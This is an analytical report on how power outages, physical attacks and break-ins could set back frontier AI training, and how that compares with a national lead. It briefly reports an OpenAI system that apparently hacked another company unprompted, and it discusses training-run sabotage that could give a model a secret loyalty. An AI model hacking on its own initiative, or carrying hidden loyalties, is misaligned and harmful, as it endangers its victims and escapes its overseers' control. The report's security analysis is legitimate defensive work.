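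Batteries are most useful when paired with generators. They respond within milliseconds, and some gas engines can start in under ten seconds without outside power. The batteries for Meta's Bowling Green campus can deliver 339 MW for two hours, almost as much as its 350 MW power plant. This gives operators time to start other generators or save their work. It also protects the campus from short, repeated interruptions, which could otherwise let an attacker waste a lot of computing time with little effort.

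Spare equipment doesn't prevent an outage, but when a large transformer is damaged, it can shorten the outage from years to weeks. Anthropic proposes that the government help build strategic reserves of grid equipment and turbines. A shared reserve costs each company less than buying its own spares, but the government would have to decide who gets equipment first after an attack on several sites.

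Operators can reduce the need for spares by using many small machines. Meta's El Paso plant will have 813 gas generators of 450 kilowatts each, so losing ten would remove just over 1 percent of its power. SpaceXAI has ordered five turbines that average 380 MW, which should be more efficient, but losing one would remove much more power. Using many machines also requires more maintenance and offers no protection if the gas supply fails.

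A second campus protects against the widest range of attacks, because it can keep working after a fire or missile strike at the first, which backup power can't prevent. Keeping a campus idle as a backup is also by far the most expensive option. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion. Companies instead keep all their campuses busy, and finding enough free chips to continue an interrupted run will get harder as runs grow. In 2025, Anthropic expected to use a 2,000 MW data center for a single run in 2027 and a 5,000 MW one in 2028, and few companies will have another site that large to spare.

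## How an outage turns into lost training time

A short power cut sets training back by more than the length of the outage, but a long one may set it back by much less than its length if the developer can continue training at another site. A simple formula gives the approximate loss in each case, and the assumptions behind both formulas can be checked against recent evidence.

### How a training run survives interruptions

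In each step of a training run, thousands of chips process a batch of data and combine their results to update the model. Most large runs need every chip to finish the step, so one broken machine stops the whole run. The developer then swaps in a spare machine, loads the latest checkpoint and repeats any work done since it was saved.

Large training runs routinely stop and restart. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, describes a run on 6,144 chips that lasted 21.9 days and recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. Half of the recoveries reached a new training step within 9.7 minutes. The chips then took most of an hour to return to full speed, so Reflection estimates that a typical restart loses about an hour of training time. In 19 cases, the run crashed again before reaching full speed.

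Useful training took up 77 percent of the run's time. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days and lost roughly another 3.3 days to interruptions. The useful share rose to 92.3 percent in the last 3.4 days, after the company improved its fault detection and changed how often it saved checkpoints.

Bigger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta, 2026) reports that training on about 32,000 chips was productive 95 to 97 percent of the time. With 100,000 chips, something failed every 18 minutes and recovery took 10 minutes, which left 44 percent of the time for training. The paper's new method raises that figure to 80 percent by restarting only the group of chips that contains the broken machine while the other groups keep working. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run had 419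 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips, but still spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

Developers have built these recovery systems mainly to handle broken machines, not blackouts. Of the 678 unexpected interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified, two involved system cooling, and their list has no separate category for power. But Reflection has had several power failures that made its entire fleet unusable. It keeps two of the 18 machines in each rack as spares, which don't help when the whole site loses power.

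### The cost of a short outage

The average loss from a short outage has three parts:

time lost = C/2 + O + R

On average, a developer loses *C*/2 + *O* + *R* of training time to an outage, where *C* is the time between checkpoints, *O* is the length of the outage and *R* is the time needed to restart. A failure can come at any moment between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work. With hourly checkpoints, a six-hour outage and a one-hour restart, the average loss is 0.5 + 6 + 1 = 7.5 hours.

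The half-interval rule is fairly accurate in practice. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of training on 504 chips, measured the training time lost in 23 runs that ended abnormally. Checkpoints were 2.2 hours apart at the main stage, so the rule predicts an average loss of 1.1 hours, and the measured average was 0.98 hours. Losses were uneven, partly because operators deliberately stopped some runs just after saving a checkpoint.

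Saving more often would help only a little in a long power cut. Meta's system saves a full checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. Saving that often would reduce the 7.5-hour loss by 13 minutes. Reflection copies its checkpoints in the background, so frequent saving hardly slows training.

The restart time is much less certain. Reflection's figure of one hour comes from a run in which the rest of the site usually kept working. After a site-wide power cut, staff must first restore the cooling, storage and networks, and some machines may not restart at all. Reflection tests every repaired machine for 2 to 2.5 hours before letting it rejoin a run. If the restart took 12 hours instead of one, the run would lose 18.5 hours of training time to the six-hour outage.

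Each interruption adds restart time and lost work, so several short outages take away more training time than one long outage of the same total length. Six one-hour outages would take away 15 hours, twice as much as a single six-hour outage.

A loss of 7.5 hours is still small by industry standards, about a tenth of what Reflection lost to ordinary interruptions in three weeks.

### When a site is down for months

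A developer with several sites doesn't stop when it loses one. Suppose the lost site holds a share *s* of the developer's usable computing and stays down for *D* days. The other sites keep working, so in that time the developer does as much as it would normally do in (1 − s)D days. It falls behind by the rest:

delay = D − (1 − s)D = sD

If it loses a quarter of its computing for 180 days, the delay is 0.25 × 180 = 45 days.

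This assumes that the remaining work outlasts the outage. If the developer has only 60 days of work left when it loses a quarter of its computing, it finishes in 80 days. The delay is then 20 days, no matter how much longer the site stays down.

The formula also assumes that any site can take over the work of any other. If a training run can't move, it has to wait for repairs, and its delay approaches the full 180 days. The developer's other projects can continue, but that may matter little if the delayed run was its most important one.

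Growth in computing capacity helps a developer make up the work lost in a long outage sooner. OpenAI's spending on computing triples each year and Anthropic's quadruples, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If a developer's computing capacity triples in a year, it will be about 1.7 times as large after 180 days, enough to make up the missing 45 days of work in about 26 days. This requires the new sites to open on time, which an attacker might also try to prevent.

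### Can a training run move?

The hard part of moving a training run to another site is finding enough chips there that can work together. Copying the model is easy. Reflection's full checkpoint takes up 7.7 terabytes, which a connection of 5 gigabits per second could transfer in about three and a half hours.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) explains that companies normally train a large model in one data center because the chips have to exchange results at every step. Meta's largest clusters span several buildings, but the buildings are close together and may well share a power supply. Spreading a run this way offers little protection if the whole campus loses power.

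*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a newer method that could make a run less dependent on any one site. The method splits the chips into groups that train separately and send updates to a central program, which merges the updates that arrive without waiting for the rest. If one group loses power, the others continue, and the interrupted group catches up when it returns. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent hardware faults, a run split into eight groups did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a conventional run that could drop failed machines.

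The method also lets a developer add chips in the middle of a run. In one experiment, adding groups of chips doubled the computing power for part of the run, and training took 25 percent less time. A developer that had lost a campus could in principle use this to add rented chips at several sites.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used its method to train a model with 12 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran over real long-distance connections, but the model was much smaller than Reflection's Beam, which has about 501 billion parameters. The simulated faults were scattered hardware failures, not the loss of a campus for months. The developer also has to adopt the method before the attack, since switching training methods during an emergency would be risky.

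Reddy's simulations suggest that brief absences do little harm. On a very small task, the model's final error rose by 0.8 percent when each site missed 2 percent of the exchanges, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. It rose by about 16 percent when sites missed around a quarter of the exchanges in long outages. A small language model trained with 20 percent of the exchanges missing did only about 2 percent worse, so the results may not carry over to large models.

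Public evidence suggests that modest training runs can be moved between sites, and that the largest ones plausibly can be too. Leading developers may already do more than they have published. But estimates of the harm from a long outage today should consider both ends of the range, 45 days and 180 days.

### How much computing one site holds

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The totals below come from its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the shares compare those totals with its estimates for individual sites.

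| Developer | Computing used at the end of 2025 | Share at its largest site |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Up to 46% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | About 40% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 17% to 41% |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Up to 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Up to 13% |

Meta's range is wide because one of its campuses was growing quickly at the turn of the year. OpenAI's figure is an upper limit because OpenAI shares its largest site with Microsoft. The companies' totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's largest site has about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which could be anywhere from 27 to 56 percent of the company's total.

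Because of these differences, the formula gives a delay of about 72 days for Anthropic and no more than 23 for Google DeepMind if each had lost its largest site for 180 days and could move work freely.

Anthropic's computing has probably become less concentrated since then. Epoch AI expected the company's largest site to reach about 820,000 H100-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If Anthropic's total computing capacity has grown as fast as its spending, that site now holds less than a fifth of that total. But the largest sites are also growing quickly, and a developer has good reason to put its biggest training run in its biggest site. Its most important run could therefore be in one place even if most of its computing is elsewhere.

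### Whether replacement chips are available

A developer the size of OpenAI at the end of 2025 would have needed about 436,000 H100-equivalents to replace a quarter of its computing. The world has far more than that. Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million by then, while the five developers in the table used about 6 million in total. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped another 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips.

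But other customers are already using most of these chips. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Even small orders can be hard to fill. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, reports that getting a single eight-chip machine required running a program that checked for a free one every two seconds, until the team got one on October 2.

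A large replacement would probably have to come from a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. They could reassign chips from their other customers or their own products, but some of them compete with the developer. A government could press them to cooperate after an attack on a project it considered vital. Without such pressure, a developer couldn't count on renting hundreds of thousands of chips at short notice, and any it found might be spread over too many places for a conventional training run.

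### Who gives up computing

The 45-day estimate also assumes that all of the developer's work slows down equally, but the developer has to choose between serving its users, running research experiments and training its next model.

OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and users in 2025. If a company with that split lost a quarter of its computing and kept serving users in full, research would lose half of its share. The research delay would then double:

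delay to research = sD / r = 0.25 × 180 / 0.5 = 90 days

Here *r* is the share of computing that normally goes to research, and the formula holds when *r* is larger than *s*. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, so the same loss would slow its research less.

The company could instead protect research by limiting what its customers can use. That might avoid the delay entirely, but it would cost revenue that pays for future computing, and customers could leave for competitors. A company would probably be more willing to do this for a few days than for six months.

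A developer could also protect its main training run by postponing experiments. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* suggests that this could free plenty of compute. But researchers use experiments to decide how to build the next model, so postponing them might delay that model instead. An outsider who saw the current model released on schedule could easily underestimate the damage.

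### The daily cost of an idle gigawatt

Foxconn, which builds AI servers, estimates that a gigawatt data center with Nvidia's current Vera Rubin hardware costs $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. About $32 billion of that pays for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each. If the owner spreads the full cost over five years, each idle day wastes:

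$47 billion ÷ (5 × 365) ≈ $26 million

PC Gamer reports an outside estimate of $7.8 million per rack, which would lower the daily cost to about $23 million. Both daily cost figures are somewhat high because the buildings should last much longer than five years. The owner also saves up to $3.6 million a day on electricity while the site is off, if its contract allows.

Rental prices give a higher figure. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, uses a rental price of $3,800 a month for one of Nvidia's previous-generation GB300 chips and allows 3.1 kilowatts for each, including cooling. A gigawatt would supply about 323,000 of them, which would rent for about $40 million a day. Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn falls between the two, at $27 million to $33 million a day.

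A loss of 7.5 hours therefore costs between $8 million and $13 million. By comparison, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $100 million a day. A 180-day outage would waste about $4.7 billion of equipment value, because the chips would sit idle for a tenth of their five-year life. If the developer rents the site, who bears the loss depends on the contract.

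### Which outages could change a national lead

The gap between the leading American and Chinese models is hard to measure. As a rough guide, the best models with freely downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. In hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. These comparisons cover only released models.

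The table compares several outages to a four-month lead, or about 120 days. All but the first assume that the site holds a quarter of the developer's computing.

| Outage | Delay | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 7.5 hours | 0.3% |
| 4 days, work can't move | About 4 days | 3% |
| 180 days, work can move | 45 days | 38% |
| 180 days, work can move, users keep full service | 90 days for research | 75% |
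| 180 days, work can't move | About 180 days | 150% |

Nearly all the power grid outages that hackers and saboteurs have caused lasted hours or a few days. Outages that short would hardly affect a lead of this size unless an attacker repeated them for months. If the developer can move work to other sites, an outage at a site with a quarter of its computing would have to last 480 days to use up the whole lead. Few kinds of damage would keep a site down that long, though the wait for a new large transformer can be longer.

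The table also covers only one company. If OpenAI fell 45 days behind, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could continue at full speed, and the American lead might shrink by much less than that. To delay the United States by 45 days, an attacker would have to take away about a quarter of the computing at every leading developer, or hit a project so far ahead that no other American company could take its place. The attacker would also have to keep its own AI work going despite any retaliation.

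Short outages would matter more if AI began to speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's security forecast puts the Chinese project's research speed at 200 times normal in December 2027. At that speed, a four-day outage would lose the project more than two years' worth of research at the normal pace, and a lead of a few days could be as valuable as a lead of months is today.

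## Cutting off supplies compared with breaking into the cluster

Most power cuts would set a developer's training back by hours or days, while a break-in could let the attacker copy the finished model or damage it without anyone noticing. A state choosing between them would consider what it could gain as well as how easily it could get in. Public evidence suggests the leading AI developers can't yet keep out a determined state, which weakens the case for attacking their power supply instead.

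### How well developers can resist a break-in

Security is usually measured against five levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in a 2024 report for RAND. The levels describe how well a company protects a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
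| SL2 | Professional hackers making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime gangs and disloyal staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Most of those states' top-priority operations |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of a RAND report, reports 38 distinct kinds of attack. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The RAND team estimated how feasible each attack would be for attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states.

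Outsiders have to guess which level a developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk at an AI safety event, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and others well behind. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3, though it noted that Anthropic had adopted some measures closer to SL4. If either estimate is right, these companies might stop a criminal gang but probably not a state that made them a priority. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report that draws on 21 experts, found that new data centers were not on track to resist advanced states.

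In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) cite an expert who expected SL4 to take at least 18 months to two years and SL5 to require entirely new buildings. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its models from states, and that Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4. It judged that neither company was on track to be ready by the time AI dramatically sped up AI research.

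Thiergart also co-leads the SL5 Task Force, which wants developers to be able to reach the top security level by 2028 or 2029. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft standard.

Better protection against theft could make a power cut more damaging. The draft keeps each store of protected weights inside one facility and limits how much data can leave it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it impossible to train a model across several sites. A developer that can't train across sites might have to wait for repairs after losing one.

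Research methods and design know-how are also worth stealing, and they are harder to contain than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to them. A spy can learn some of them from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, without going near the cluster.

AI is also making break-ins faster. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and confirmation of an attack that uses it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The same tools can help defenders find flaws first, but a company has to fix those flaws as quickly as attackers learn to exploit them.

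### Intrusions on the public record

In 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private details about its technology. IAPS reports that the company didn't notify the authorities, because it believed the hacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. In April 2026, an unauthorized group reportedly used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The group got in on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release.

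*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which Cathedral, a startup that sells security tools, tested Anthropic's defenses under a program that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, according to *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post story. Anthropic said they hadn't reached its AI code, model weights or customers' conversations with its models.

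The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral says it got in within 12 hours. Anthropic says the researchers first spent several days failing to get through its own software, and that its monitoring had flagged some of their activity before they reported it. But the researchers saw internal chats about advanced models, and a state could use chats like these to decide when to strike, even without access to the model weights.

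Disloyal staff are another route into the cluster. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who took more than 500 documents. An AI system may also do the hacking. CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack* reports that an OpenAI system broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling it to.

No company appears to have publicly confirmed that a foreign state stole a leading model's weights or secretly damaged a training run. Harris and Harris report that insiders told them states were regularly stealing weights, but they don't name the insiders or the companies. The public record probably understates break-ins compared with power cuts, because successful spies leave few traces, while everyone working at a data center would notice it losing power.

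### What the Gladstone inspection found

Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, AI researchers and data center executives. In November 2024, they went with former special forces operators and intelligence staff to visit a data center that housed AI clusters for a large technology company.

One former operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of an AI data center. When asked how long recovery would take, the head of security at one site replied, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris conclude that an attacker could close a $2 billion facility for more than six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000. If the owner spreads the cost of the facility over five years, a six-month closure wastes about $200 million.

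The estimate deserves attention because these people had relevant experience, and one of them would have had to manage the repairs. But it is untested and concerns one site. The sources are anonymous, and heavy redactions prevent other experts from checking the reasoning. The budget also probably leaves out much of what a state would spend to prepare the operation and hide its involvement.

The estimate is for a physical attack on the facility, so it is of little use for judging the cost of blacking out a campus through the grid. It also doesn't show that breaking into the cluster is harder, since Harris and Harris believe that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies already. Comparing their $20,000 with the task force's $1 billion would be misleading, because no developer is known to have reached the security level that would force an attacker to spend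 that much.

Another former operator said that owners could block the cheapest versions of the attack with simple, inexpensive additions. An attacker might therefore get only one good opportunity, because other owners would have strong reason to install the same protection after the first successful attack. Harris and Harris found other serious weaknesses, and they don't say that all of those would be as cheap to fix.

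Even if the estimate is right, closing one such facility might not delay a large developer much. A $2 billion site is worth about 5 percent of today's largest campus. If a developer had that share of its computing there and could move the work, a 180-day closure would delay it by:

0.05 × 180 = 9 days

The delay could be much longer if the site held equipment or work that the developer couldn't replace.

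Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris heard of one real attempt to attack a component of a similar data center. It failed, but would have closed the site for months if it had succeeded. They also heard that intellectual property was stolen from an American company's AI data center. Both accounts are secondhand and don't name the companies, so they show at most that attackers have tried both routes.

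### Four routes compared

"Observed" entries in the table come from real incidents, mostly at targets other than AI campuses. "Estimated" entries are based on models or expert judgment, and "unknown" means there is little useful public evidence.

| | Break-in | Cyberattack on a utility | Physical attack on the grid | Direct strike on a data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Staff, suppliers or company networks (observed) | Utility controls, after months of preparation (observed) | Presence near the equipment, or missiles and drones (observed) | Missiles or drones in range (observed), or a covert team (estimated) |
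| Likely duration | Weeks or months for hidden damage (estimated) | Hours (observed), perhaps days (estimated) | About 4 days (observed), or over a year without a spare transformer (estimated) | Months (observed) |
| Harm to bystanders | Small at first (estimated) | Up to 225,000 customers without power (observed) | Tens of thousands of customers, and far more in wartime (observed) | Disrupted banking, payments and health services (observed) |
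| Deniability | Good while hidden (estimated) | Limited after an investigation (observed) | Little for missiles (observed), unknown for covert saboteurs | Little for missiles (observed), unknown for a covert team |
| Information gained | Internal messages (observed), possibly models (estimated) | Documents about the grid (observed) | Little or none (estimated) | Little or none (estimated) |

The estimate of a days-long outage from a cyberattack comes from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). In one of its scenarios, a highly capable state attacks a small utility and cuts power to tens of thousands of customers for hours or days, which also affects hospitals, telecommunications and factories. In another, about a million customers lose power. These scenarios are modeling assumptions and don't account for a data center's backup power.

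By these measures, hacking a utility looks like a poor way to stop one campus. It requires long preparation, usually produces a short outage, and harms many people who have nothing to do with AI. It might be more useful to a state that wanted to disrupt a whole region during a war, which is the motive American officials attribute to Volt Typhoon.

Direct strikes have caused the longest confirmed shutdowns of data centers, but mostly in countries already at war. A covert physical attack might cause a long outage and leave the attacker some deniability. Gladstone's estimate makes that plausible, but no state is publicly known to have done it to an AI data center.

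### Why the easier attack may not be the better one

An operator notices a power cut immediately, and staff can start repairs, move some of the work and call investigators the same day. A hidden fault in a training run can waste months of computing before anyone looks for it, and the developer may blame its own mistakes.

According to *AI Integrity* (2026), the easier forms of such corruption could make a model less capable, less reliable or slower to run. Harder forms could give it a secret loyalty, so that it serves someone other than its owner while appearing normal. A power cut cannot alter a model in these ways. Corrupting the data used in early training may not even require access to the company's systems.

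Theft also helps the attacker directly. A state that was six months behind could catch up with its rival's current model by stealing it, while an outage would not improve the attacker's own AI. Some national security professionals told Harris and Harris that China might do both: wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed, and then sabotage the company's remaining work in a deniable way. The sabotage would protect what China had gained from the break-in.

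Thiergart points out that theft becomes less useful once the rivals are equally advanced, because there is less to steal. She expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems can do most AI research themselves, when even a short delay could be decisive. The value of a short delay is the strongest argument for attacking the power supply, but it would also make secret sabotage inside the cluster more attractive.

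Power cuts have some advantages over breaking into the cluster. The attacker doesn't need to understand how the victim trains its models, and can usually tell from outside whether the attack worked. Someone who corrupts a training run may never learn whether the developer found the problem and returned to an earlier checkpoint. Unlike hidden sabotage, a visible outage can also serve as a warning.

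Some experts think data center owners neglect their supporting equipment. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, said that hackers who compromised systems such as cooling could shut down all the computers. Dave Wulf, a former Homeland Security official, also warned in the article that an attack on a power or water system could stop an AI data center and then affect banks, hospitals and other services that rely on it.

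There is no good public estimate of how far those effects would spread. CISA had planned to study them, but Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that a partial government shutdown had halted the work.

A country can also limit a rival's electricity without attacking anything. Harris and Harris report claims by former counterintelligence and special operations staff that Chinese entities secretly fund environmental lawsuits against American data centers. They also expect China to delay shipments of transformers and generators if the race becomes close enough. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) suggests that propaganda could exploit local opposition to data centers and the power and water projects that serve them.

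The public evidence for such a campaign is thin, and many Americans oppose data centers for their own reasons. But lawsuits and late deliveries can delay a campus by months without cutting power to hospitals. They are also much harder to treat as an act of war, though they work only against sites that are still being built or need new parts.

### Attribution and retaliation

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) says that the US government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack. Proving it publicly is harder because the evidence may come from secret sources, so an attacker can keep denying responsibility even when the government is confident enough to respond.

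Cheap physical attacks are also harder to attribute. Investigators would have a short list of suspects if only a few states could disable a campus, but if $20,000 of equipment is enough, the culprit could be a criminal, an activist or a foreign agent. Harris and Harris therefore argue that owners should make attacks difficult enough that investigators could attribute a successful one, which would make the threat of retaliation credible. Under this approach, modest protection could deter a state even if it couldn't stop every attack.

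*AI Integrity* argues that fear of exposure, diplomatic consequences and retaliation deters states from corrupting American models, but still considers states the most likely to try. These fears would presumably deter states more from attacking electricity, because the victim's government would also have to answer to voters who had lost power.

Gekker and colleagues find that the United States hasn't said what would happen to a state that stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. They want a detailed and mostly secret policy for officials, along with a shorter and vaguer public warning. The responses they mention include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures. They also warn that naming AI data centers as vital assets could show rivals which targets matter most.

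Broad US and Chinese policy statements leave plenty of room for retaliation. In its 2011 cyberspace strategy, the US government reserves the right to answer hostile acts with any necessary means, including military force. In its 2019 defense white paper, China promises not to attack unless attacked, but to counterattack if it is. Neither document states whether cutting power to a company's data center would count as an attack on the country.

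That vagueness may deter some attackers, but it also makes miscalculation easier. A state might intend a six-hour outage at one campus as a limited warning, while the victim sees it as the start of a larger attack on the grid. The danger would be greatest if the victim had already found hackers in its utilities' networks and couldn't tell what else they might switch off.

### What international law says

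The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other except in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Governments don't generally treat spying as force, and they tend to respond to it with criminal charges, sanctions or expulsions. A cyberattack could count as force if its effects resembled those of a bombing, but governments haven't agreed on which attacks qualify. A state therefore has another reason, a legal one, to prefer stealing a model to cutting off a city's supplies.

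Sabotage in peacetime would be hard to defend legally. A training run isn't an armed attack, so most lawyers would probably reject self-defense as a justification for sabotaging one, although supporters of MAIM hope governments will come to see a bid for superintelligence differently. In 2015, a UN group that included the United States and China agreed that states shouldn't use cyberattacks to deliberately damage critical infrastructure in peacetime. That commitment is voluntary, and the discovery of Volt Typhoon suggests it may do little to stop states from preparing such attacks.

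Different rules apply once a war has begun. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits attacks on objects that make an effective contribution to military action if destroying them offers a definite military advantage. China has ratified the protocol. The United States hasn't, but it accepts many similar rules. The US Defense Department's law of war manual says that electric power stations usually qualify as military targets because a country's war effort depends on them.

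Even when a power station qualifies as a military target, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. In March 2024, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over strikes on Ukraine's power plants and substations. Its judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the expected harm to civilians was clearly excessive. A state that blacked out a region to stop one AI campus could face the same objection.

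Data centers are harder to classify because soldiers and civilians may use the same computers. *AI Sovereignty* considers it plausible that states will target sites that train or run military AI. Iran and Russia gave military reasons for their 2026 strikes on data centers. Such reasons would be weaker for an attack on a campus that trained only a commercial model, but the attacker could claim that the model would soon have military uses.

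An attack on a campus's own gas plant would be easier to justify in wartime than one on a shared substation, because fewer civilians depend on the plant. The 1977 protocol gives nuclear power plants special protection, with narrow exceptions, because damage could release radiation. These rules affect how much support an attacker would lose and how strongly other states might react, but they don't physically protect a campus.

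### What is known about Chinese sites

The United States would face the same choice if it wanted to slow a Chinese project, but outsiders know much less about China's AI data centers. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's site at Horinger gives some idea of its size but doesn't cover how long the site could run without the grid, whether its cooling has backup power, or which models Huawei trains there.

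Large sites are hard to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments could find them by monitoring electricity grids and off-grid power plants. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 130 MW, and a 2023 estimate counted only about 500 data centers worldwide with more than 10 MW of capacity. However, some naval reactors are large enough to power such a cluster, so a state might be able to run one off the grid. The paper is about verifying treaties and doesn't assess how Chinese sites would cope with an outage.

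Since 2022, a Chinese national program called East Data, West Computing has steered data centers toward eight regional hubs, several of them in western areas with plentiful electricity. Concentrating computing in those regions could expose more of it to a regional power failure. But state-owned companies run China's grid, so the government can order them to prioritize a data center. Domestic factories also make many of the parts these companies would need for repairs.

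In August 2022, when drought reduced hydropower in Sichuan, the province shut down many factories for more than a week to save electricity for homes. A whole province can run short of power, but the government can decide who goes without. It might keep an important AI cluster running while factories close, though there appears to be no public record of how Sichuan's data centers fared.

China has also accused the United States of hacking its energy companies. In April 2025, police in Harbin said the NSA had attacked organizations in Heilongjiang province, including some in energy, water and telecommunications, around the time of the Asian Winter Games. The police published little evidence that outsiders could check, and they didn't report a blackout or mention AI data centers. The accusation fits the expectation that large powers seek access to each other's utilities, but it is much weaker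 evidence than the technical findings on Volt Typhoon.

Nobody appears to have published an inspection of a Chinese AI data center comparable to Gladstone's visit. American intelligence agencies may know much more than they have released, but public evidence isn't enough to tell whether Chinese campuses are easier or harder to disrupt than American ones.
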